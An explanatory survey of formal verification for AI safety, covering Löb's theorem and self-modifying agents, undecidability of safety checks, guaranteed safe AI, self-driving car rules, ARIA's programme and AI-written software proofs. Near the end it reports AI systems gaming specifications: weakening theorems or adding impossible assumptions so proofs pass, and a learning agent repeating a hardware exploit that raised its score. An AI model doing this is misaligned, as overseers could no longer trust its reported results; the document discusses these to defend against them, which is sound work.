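These results assume that an agent can work out how every possible successor would behave. An agent that could do that would have little need for a more intelligent successor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) therefore look for agents that can approve a successor by a general argument.

Suppose a drone takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. Before building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T, the drone must prove in T that building it is safe. The successor will do only what T proves safe, so the drone has to prove, in T, that whatever T proves safe really is safe.

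Löb's theorem (1955) rules this out. For any statement φ, if T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ is true", then T also proves φ. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a system can therefore show that its own proofs of a statement are sound only if it can already prove the statement.

The proof uses a standard construction to build a self-referential sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ is true". Suppose T proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true".

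1. If L is provable, T can check the proof and so also prove that L is provable. These two facts together give φ, so φ is provable too.
2. T can carry out step 1 itself, so T proves "if L is provable, then φ is provable".
3. Combining this with the assumption, T proves "if L is provable, then φ is true".
4. That sentence is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.
5. T can check this proof, so it proves that L is provable. By step 3, it then proves φ.

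This holds for any φ. If T could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true whenever T proves it, then T would also prove that dropping a parcel on a cyclist is safe.

The drone could instead prove for itself that each of the successor's actions is safe, but then it would have to do all the successor's thinking in advance.

### Ways round the theorem

The simplest way round this is to give the successor a weaker system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. If the first drone is five levels above the weakest acceptable system, it can have five generations of descendants. Each generation can prove less than the one before, and the last can't approve a successor.

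Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that avoid this weakening from one successor to the next. One uses an endless series of systems, each of which can rely on the next one's proofs under a condition that holds in every case anyone could check. However, these systems also prove that standard set theory contains a contradiction, which mathematicians generally reject. The other construction uses an unspecified number k. If the successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, the parent may conclude that it is safe for k − 1. The number can be as large as anyone likes, but the guarantee covers only finitely many steps, and it's unclear what k should mean to the agent.

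Other proposals weaken the logic. The proof above depends on three rules about provability, including the one that lets T check its own proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief contain all three, so they become inconsistent once they allow sentences like L. It offers two logics that avoid this, but they give up some of the usual assumptions about what an agent knows.

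The forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the problem disappears because an agent that acts on any proof must already believe that its logic is sound, and it can extend this belief to other agents' proofs. But an agent that uses this belief to approve successors is reasoning in a stronger system, which consists of T and the belief that T is sound. It can approve a successor that uses only T. To approve one that reasons exactly as it does, it would also need to believe that the stronger system is sound.

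A more practical engineering solution is to have the designers judge whether T is reliable, so that the drone never has to prove it. They can add a second rule that lets the drone build any successor that provably follows both rules. If the designers accept T's proofs, they can conclude that every generation follows the rules and takes only safe actions. The drawback is that no generation can adopt a better proof system, and a false axiom in T would affect them all. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) similarly suggests restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite, or letting the successor prove theorems but not act.

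Another approach replaces proof with expected utility. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives conditions under which an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. In the simplest case, the agent chooses its whole policy at the start, and outcomes depend only on what it does. Rewriting itself would then gain it nothing that it couldn't get by choosing the new behaviour directly. But such an agent has already planned everything, so it never has to rely on a later self whose choices it can't predict.

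In Demski and colleagues' more realistic theorem, the agent chooses one action at a time without knowing its later choices. The proof assumes that each modification changes only one later choice, and that the agent values its own future choice at least as highly as the best option it will have. They compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They regard their results as preliminary sketches. Under the theorems, an agent would preserve a bad utility function as readily as a good one.

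### No program can check every agent

Nayebi proves that no program, however fast the computer, can determine for every agent in every environment whether harm could ever occur. People therefore cannot build a fully general checker to use instead of relying on the agent's own reasoning. The proof uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program solves the halting problem in every case. If a program H did, we could write another program, G, that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. G then does the opposite, running for ever if H's answer is yes and stopping if it is no. When G is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about G and therefore cannot exist.

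No safety checker can give the right verdict on every system. For any program P, we could build a drone that hovers harmlessly while its computer runs P, then drops a parcel on a cyclist if P stops. The drone causes harm exactly when P stops, so a checker that was always right would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a case that nobody can currently settle. The drone searches the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and drops the parcel if it finds one. It is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unsolved in November 2026.

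Pérez-Acle also shows that some requirements are harder to check than others. If a program ever does something forbidden, running it for long enough will reveal this, but no method can confirm the safety of every safe program. For a requirement such as "every customer eventually gets an answer", no method can confirm every case where a program meets it, and none can confirm every case where a program fails it. A customer who has waited a year might still get an answer tomorrow, and answering one customer doesn't show that the next will get an answer.

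### Does safety survive the next update?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to agents that change themselves. For many update rules, no program can determine in every case whether an update will leave an agent as safe as before. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can decide, for all programs, any property of what they compute that some programs have and others lack. Whether an agent will stay as safe after its next update is such a property.

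Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have "stopped evolving semantically", meaning that what they compute no longer changes, but this doesn't follow. Suppose a drone's program computes a setting for its motors, each update adds 2 to the setting, and the drone is unsafe if the setting is 13 or the program never produces one. A program that produces 11 is safe now but not after the next update, and no checker can identify all such programs. But a program that produces 0 will go on to produce 2, 4, 6 and so on, changing with every update without ever reaching 13, because adding 2 to an even number always gives an even number.

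Nayebi and Gumbau Mezquita also argue that using other AIs as overseers doesn't remove the limit. That is true if the overseers have to judge every possible agent, but not if they are checking systems designed to be easy to verify.

### Choosing programs that people can verify

None of these theorems shows that a particular AI can't be proved safe. Kang and Kim compare the situation to mathematics, where no program can decide for every statement whether it is a theorem, but people can still prove particular theorems. The hovering drone is hard to judge only because its designer made the parcel's release depend on an arbitrary program. A short proof showed that the earlier drone with four commands would never release a parcel without approval, however long the flight. Engineers have verified some real software in a similar way.

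A gatekeeper can be designed to approve only programs that come with a valid proof of safety. If the proof system is sound, the gatekeeper will never approve an unsafe program, but it will have to refuse some safe ones. Suppose a drone's program runs the gatekeeper on its own code and drops a parcel on a cyclist if and only if the gatekeeper approves it. A reliable gatekeeper can't approve this program, because the program would then drop the parcel. Without approval the program never drops the parcel, so the gatekeeper has to refuse a program that is safe.

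Pérez-Acle proves that any reliable set of rules that is n bits long leaves out a safe program of about n bits. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, however, such cases were not typical, and the difficulty came mainly from programs designed to cause it. A gatekeeper also needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, so it doesn't have to classify every program.

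*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) also favours programs that carry their own proofs. This would suit an AI that designs its own successors. The AI would have to find the proof, which may be very hard, while a small fixed program would only have to check it. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict themselves to agents that are easy to verify. This prediction may be right, since the restriction would exclude most large neural networks today, but it concerns what developers will choose rather than a mathematical limit.

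Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose building AIs from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, and requiring each AI always to stop after finitely many steps. The first proposal needs a rule about how operations combine. For a delivery drone, climbing to 30 metres may be safe, and so may releasing a parcel on the ground, but climbing and then releasing the parcel is not. The proof for each operation has to cover every state in which the other operations could leave the drone.

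Requiring that the AI always stop eventually doesn't make safety decidable either. Suppose that on its nth flight, a drone runs some program P for n steps, drops its parcel on a cyclist if P has stopped by then, and flies home otherwise. Every flight ends, but all of them are safe only if P never stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every P. The requirement does help if there are only finitely many possible flights, because a checker could then run them all.

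Real computers have finite memory, which makes their behaviour decidable in principle. Hibbard makes this point about the halting problem in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. A program with finite memory and no randomness or outside input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself for ever. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2<sup>8,192</sup> possible states, or about 10<sup>2,466</sup>. Gumbau Mezquita shows that checking a single finite system can take an impractical amount of computation in the worst case. Designers can avoid the worst case only by giving the program a structure that makes a shorter proof possible.

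### Checking a limited number of steps

Nayebi prefers to limit how far ahead the checker looks rather than restrict the choice of agent. He states in Proposition 5 that a fast randomised method can determine whether the probability of a violation within the next H steps is zero. The checker could do this without revealing the model's weights or its users' data.

If neither the agent nor its environment uses randomness, the checker can run them for H steps. With randomness, the result as stated is too strong. Suppose a drone's environment generates random values for the variables in a logic puzzle, and the drone drops its parcel on a cyclist if those values solve the puzzle. The probability of harm is zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast way to check whether that probability is zero would therefore solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have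 no fast solution. If the puzzle has 100 yes-or-no variables and one solution, the drone causes harm once in about 10<sup>30</sup> runs, so testers would almost certainly never see it.

Random testing can find the more common failures, but testers would need about 3 million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million runs. Even then, they would have to accept a small risk of harm rather than prove there is none.

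A time limit doesn't always make checking quick, either. Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs, any checker that is always right takes about as long as the limit.

A check limited to H steps also doesn't cover step H + 1, when the agent might build an unsafe successor. Repeating the check isn't enough to fix this. A drone checked every ten seconds might finish ten safe seconds over a lake with too little battery to reach land. Each check would also have to show that the drone will still be able to land safely at the end of the ten seconds. If the drone continues only when it passes this check, and lands when it fails, it stays safe for the whole flight, but it has to abandon some trips that it would have completed safely.

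## Carrying a proof from the model to the world

To prove that a drone can always land safely, a designer needs a mathematical description of the battery, the wind and the ground. If the real wind is stronger than the designer assumed, the proof is still valid, but the drone may not land safely.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a framework for such proofs, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

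1. The world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings.
2. The specification describes which of those effects are acceptable.
3. The verifier produces a certificate, which other people can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

The specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, and ideally the public would help decide this. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where it can't be exact, it should include too many possible outcomes rather than too few.

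For a drone, the certificate might be a proof that no flight in the world model injures anyone, or a proven limit on the probability of injury, such as one injury per million flights. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of the limit that becomes correct as the computer spends more time on it. Such an estimate is a weaker guarantee because it may still be too low when the computer stops.

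No certificate covers the chance that the world model is wrong. Suppose the probability of harm is at most $p$ when the world behaves as the model allows, and the probability that it behaves otherwise is $m$. Then

$$\Pr(\text{harm})\;\le\;p+m.$$

If $p$ is one in a million and $m$ is one in a thousand, the limit is about one in a thousand. Reducing $p$ to zero would barely lower it, so the designer should improve the world model instead of the proof.

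Engineers have done this before. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Bridge builders needed to design for a load that real traffic would almost never exceed, but they didn't need an exact model of traffic.

### Keeping a safe distance

Self-driving cars show what a proof of this kind can establish. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving technology company Mobileye, proposed a mathematical model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its rules are roughly:

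1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if another driver fails to give it.
4. Be careful where you can't see well.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* explains that the last rule can override ordinary traffic rules. If an object suddenly appears in front of the car, the car must swerve into the next lane, even across a line it normally shouldn't cross, as long as it won't hit anything there.

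The first rule becomes a formula for the smallest safe gap. Let $v_r$ be the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ the speed of the front car. The rear car takes up to $\rho$ seconds to respond, and may accelerate at up to $a$ in that time. It then brakes at $b$ or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than $B$. The gap must be at least

$$d=v_r\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b}-\frac{v_f^2}{2B}$$

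or zero if this is negative.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), $\rho$ is 0.5 seconds, $a$ is 2 m/s², $b$ is 4 m/s² and $B$ is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 m/s before it brakes. It needs another 21²/8, or about 55.1 metres, to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

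A car that keeps this gap, and brakes as the formula requires whenever the gap becomes too small, never hits the car in front. The proof works because the formula assumes the worst combination of events that the model allows. But if the rear car's brakes are worn and manage only 3 m/s², less than the model assumes, it hits the stopped front car at 10.5 m/s, or about 38 km/h.

Even with good brakes, the car can crash if someone runs into it from behind or an oncoming driver crosses the centre line too late for it to swerve. In a piece on the American Friends of the Hebrew University website, the proposers of RSS accept that a self-driving car can't avoid accidents caused by actions beyond its control, but claim that it can avoid causing one. In the model, every crash involves at least one driver who broke the rules, so nobody would crash if everyone followed them.

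The conclusion about blame also depends on the numbers people put into the formula. If a regulator assumed that front cars never brake harder than 6 m/s², the required gap would fall to about 32 metres. A car following at 32 metres would be blameless under the rules if it hit a car that braked at 8 m/s². No proof can determine which number is right, because that depends on how hard real cars brake and how much risk people accept.

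The car must also measure the gap correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that combining independent sensors can greatly reduce the failure rate. If a camera and a radar each miss a car once in 10,000 cases, and their failures are independent, both miss it once in 100 million. But if heavy snow blinds both sensors once in a million cases, the true rate is at least 100 times the calculated rate.

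### Can anyone write the world model?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that roads are an easy case. They say that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a proof could use, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell with 2 billion atoms, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A later map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at the same resolution would need about 1.4 million petabytes.

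The critics add that most existing proofs about machines are about their software. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the tool did not cover dust, parachutes or faulty transistors. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

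Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes the related objection that the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He likes formal verification and maintains Hypothesis, a software testing tool with about a million users, but he would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong and why.

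One of his examples comes from Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, which includes a proposal about machines that make DNA. He takes this to require a proof that each sequence is safe for humans, and says this would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Supporters reply that they meant to prove something much simpler, that the machine can make only the sequences on a list approved by biologists. This proof is feasible because it would be about the machine's software and locks, not the human body, but biologists would still have to decide which sequences belong on the list.

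Supporters also reply, more generally, that a world model has to be true but doesn't have to be exact. Suppose a wind of up to 15 m/s can push a drone at most 3 metres off course. If the drone's route stays 5 metres from a wall, a designer can prove that the drone won't hit the wall without predicting the wind. The world model only has to allow for every wind up to 15 m/s, and the real wind has to stay within that limit.

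A higher limit would hold on more days but be less useful. If the model allowed for hurricanes and the possible drift rose to 30 metres, the drone could hardly deliver anywhere in a town. The dispute is about whether a world model's assumptions can be cautious enough to be true without ruling out every useful action. Engineers can often build such a model for wind and brakes, but critics doubt that anyone can build one for people. If the only safe assumption is that a message might persuade the dispatcher to do anything, the drone can be proved safe only if it sends no messages.

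Supporters also propose monitoring the AI while it runs and switching to a simple backup system when observations don't fit the model. One critic replies that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless, but when a guarantee has conditions, the monitor can check whether they still hold. For example, a drone that measures a wind of 14 m/s can land before the wind reaches the limit. Monitoring helps only if it detects the problem in time for the backup to work, though, and a drone whose model doesn't include cyclists may detect nothing unusual when it drops a parcel on one.

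I think the critics are right about AI systems that talk to people or do open-ended work, but the supporters are right about machines that can affect the world in only a few well-understood ways.

### The computer is part of the world too

Many proofs treat the agent as a mathematical rule that sits outside its environment. A real agent runs on a computer that has mass, gets hot, uses power and takes time to calculate. In the driving example, the response time $\rho$ includes the time the computer needs to recognise a hazard. If the designers install a larger network and $\rho$ rises from 0.5 to 1 second, the safe gap at 20 m/s rises from 40.4 to 56.5 metres. Even if the new network makes better decisions, the car may crash if nobody updates $\rho$ in the model.

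Hardware can also violate the assumptions of a proof about software. On some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row can change bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. A program can therefore alter data that it has no permission to write. A proof that only the dispatcher can change the drone's approval light may assume that memory changes only when a program writes to it, which would be false on such a chip.

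An agent that plans with the same incomplete model wouldn't deliberately use this effect, but an agent that learns from experience might trigger it by accident and repeat it if its score went up. Designers can't rely on giving the agent a complete model of its own hardware, since even AIXI's enormous prior doesn't include AIXI's own computer. They can instead write proofs that assume cautious limits on the hardware, such as a maximum time for a calculation, and then test whether the hardware stays within them.

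### What became of Britain's programme

The British agency ARIA has narrowed the aims of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, the largest public attempt to build guaranteed safe AI. Technical Area 1 was to develop languages for writing world models, specifications and certificates. Technical Area 2 was to develop a general-purpose workflow in which a leading AI would use those languages.

In November 2025, the programme's director, David Dalrymple, said in an interview with ARIA (2025) that the programme had stopped choosing a team for the second area. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists that call for proposals as cancelled. Instead, the first area has grown from its original focus on control of physical systems to include a broader set of tools for verifying software and hardware.

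ARIA attributes the change to rapid progress in AI. Its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. ARIA now plans an open-source toolkit that lets large groups of AI agents produce verified software and other designs, and wants to show the toolkit's value in cybersecurity first. Dalrymple has since become a technical advisor to the programme.

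So far the programme has mainly produced research. The theory teams were supposed to write a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models and certificates. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some of their projects as closed, including one on the core representation, and others as active, including one at Oxford on certifying AI agents. Funding for cybersecurity work is open. Because ARIA cancelled the second area before choosing a team, the programme hasn't produced the general-purpose system it was originally meant to demonstrate.

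### Proofs about real software

Verified software has advanced much faster. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification startup, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project took a few weeks, whereas such work used to take experts years.

The team started with fuzz tests, which feed a library many random inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned each test into a specification that covers every input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each specification requires the program to exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). There are about 2 to the power of 500 million such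 inputs, so no amount of testing could cover them all. Claude wrote the proofs, and a small program called the Rocq kernel checked every step.

The proofs are about the compiled code that the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their total length at about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. No person could read that much, but only the checker has to process it.

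Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Certain inputs made the program write past the end of its allotted memory, which an attacker can sometimes exploit to take over a computer.

A proof like this could show that no radio message can crash the program that receives a drone's shutdown orders. It wouldn't show that the program obeys the orders, because it could ignore every one without crashing. For some software, Claude proved more than the absence of crashes. It proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows the published standard for its data format.

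The guarantees hold in a model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a single thread. They don't cover programs that do several things at once, libraries loaded while a program runs, or faulty hardware. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run the libraries the guarantees are about on other processors and load them differently.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a first step towards proofs about more typical computers. The team proved a security property of a whole program on x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers. The proof allows the program to crash while starting up. It also assumes that the program runs on one specific processor, that Linux always grants certain requests for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. These assumptions are much easier to check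 than assumptions about how people will react to an AI, which is a good reason to begin with software.

### Proofs about neural networks

The software around a network is easier to verify than the network itself. Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for current tools. He also warns against proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) found images that fooled networks that a verifier had wrongly certified as robust because it ignored rounding.

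Researchers have verified useful properties of very small networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues studied networks of 300 neurons each from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for instance, that when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed, the network never classifies the situation as free of conflict. Because each network took only five numbers as input, the designers could state exactly which situations the property covered.

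Proofs about larger networks cover much narrower properties. The field's annual competition has included VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Verifiers have proved that, for particular photographs, small changes to the pixels can't change the label. Such a proof could show that slightly brightening one photograph of a road won't make the network label it a "driveway". It wouldn't show that the network recognises other roads, or that it isn't looking for yellow mats.

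Large networks are hard to verify partly because verifiers track ranges of values instead of single numbers. Suppose one neuron outputs $x$, another outputs $-x$, and the next layer adds them. The sum is always 0. But if $x$ can be anything from 0 to 1, a verifier that tracks the two neurons separately computes a range of −1 to 1 for the sum. Over many layers, the ranges can become so wide that the verifier can't rule out either label. More careful methods track how the values are related, but they take much longer.

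Another method can handle networks with hundreds of millions of parameters. It adds random noise to an image many times and uses the label that the network gives most often. If that label leads by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no small change to the image can alter the result. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used this method to certify correct labels for 71% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, because it relies on random samples. It also covers only tiny changes, which amount to about a third of one brightness level out of 255 when spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

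These methods treat the network mostly as a list of calculations. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, instead uses an understanding of how the network works to shorten the proof. The networks were tiny transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained to pick the largest number from a short list. There are about 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, so a computer can prove how accurate the network is by trying them all, but this becomes impossible as the lists get longer.

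A shorter proof might show that the network pays most attention to the largest number and then copies it. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. They found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and that more accurate understanding gave better guarantees. The main obstacle was network behaviour they couldn't explain. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each small unexplained error, and these worst cases add up even if the real errors mostly cancel out.

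Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later applied the idea to networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof method runs three times as fast as trying every case, and guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Checking all 14,400 cases is already quick, so the result matters as a test of their explanation. The method also guarantees only average accuracy, which is not enough for theorems that need a limit on the largest error.

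Supporters of guaranteed safe AI mostly agree that these methods cannot verify large language models. They would leave the model unverified and put a small, verified gatekeeper between it and the world. The gatekeeper would let through only plans that came with a valid proof. This works well when the gatekeeper can check what it needs directly, as when it compares DNA sequences with an approved list. A drone's gatekeeper would have the same weakness as Balogh's rule, because it would probably depend on another network to recognise a road.

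### What changes when proofs are cheap

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, forecast that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary software development. It doesn't matter how many mistakes an AI makes when writing proofs, because the checker rejects every invalid proof and the AI can try again. Less than a year later, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, judged that the forecast had come true. But he still doesn't feel confident when he hears that a system is "formally verified", because such systems can have bugs.

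A checker can't verify that a theorem's assumptions mean what people intended, as Li's continuity axiom showed, or that they describe the real program. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe an AI that had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51. The right answer is 45. The AI added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the false claim.

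A safety theorem for a drone could fail in the same way. If its assumptions about the weather contradicted each other, the theorem would be true but would not apply to any flight.

Such mistakes are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that got 89.5% of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile in Lean, although only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another test, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a database program, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the description from the paper that introduced the underlying algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Leading models' descriptions scored close to 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real program.

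Training may make this worse. If an AI is rewarded when a proof succeeds, it can get the reward by weakening the theorem instead of fixing the bug. This is another form of reward hacking, in which the AI exploits the specification.

Automatic checks can catch some empty specifications. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) proposes a check that rejects a proof unless the property it establishes refers to something in a separate specification file. But a specification could define "safe" as a condition that is always true, and a proof that used this definition would pass. Somebody still has to compare the definition with what people meant by "safe".

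That reading can take more effort than the proofs. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the cryptography company Succinct, describes checking the company's own protocols in Lean. Claude produced the proofs with little help, but the definitions and theorem statements that people had to trust were harder to write. Reviewers found these much easier to judge with the English and Lean versions side by side. The work also showed that one protocol had a slightly weaker privacy property than the company had claimed.

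Testing is still useful after a proof because it can check the proof's assumptions. *Keel* (2026) presents a verified program that checks proofs inside the Linux kernel. Its developers tested it on about 64 million altered certificates to see whether the compiled program behaved on a real computer as it did in their model. It never crashed or hung, while the same tests found several bugs in an existing checker. Anthropic's team similarly tested an interpreter for part of the Python language. Claude had proved that the interpreter matched a formal description of Python, and the team compared it with standard Python on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge cases.

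World models are harder to test in this way. A computer can run millions of random programs overnight, but it can't try out millions of streets or dispatchers without simulating them, and the simulation is itself a world model. When proofs take little effort, designers can work out what follows from many different world models, which may show them which assumptions matter most. They then have to check those assumptions by measuring the actual wind, brakes or people.

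Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the use of AI to write verified software, but he doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety. Some tasks will still need machine learning, because explicit programs won't do them as well. And a verified tool can become part of an unsafe agent if someone repeatedly asks it for the best next action and carries out the answer. Even if each answer comes with a flawless proof, the drone in Levine's example will still set the pizza down in traffic if the map in the proof marks a highway as the delivery address.
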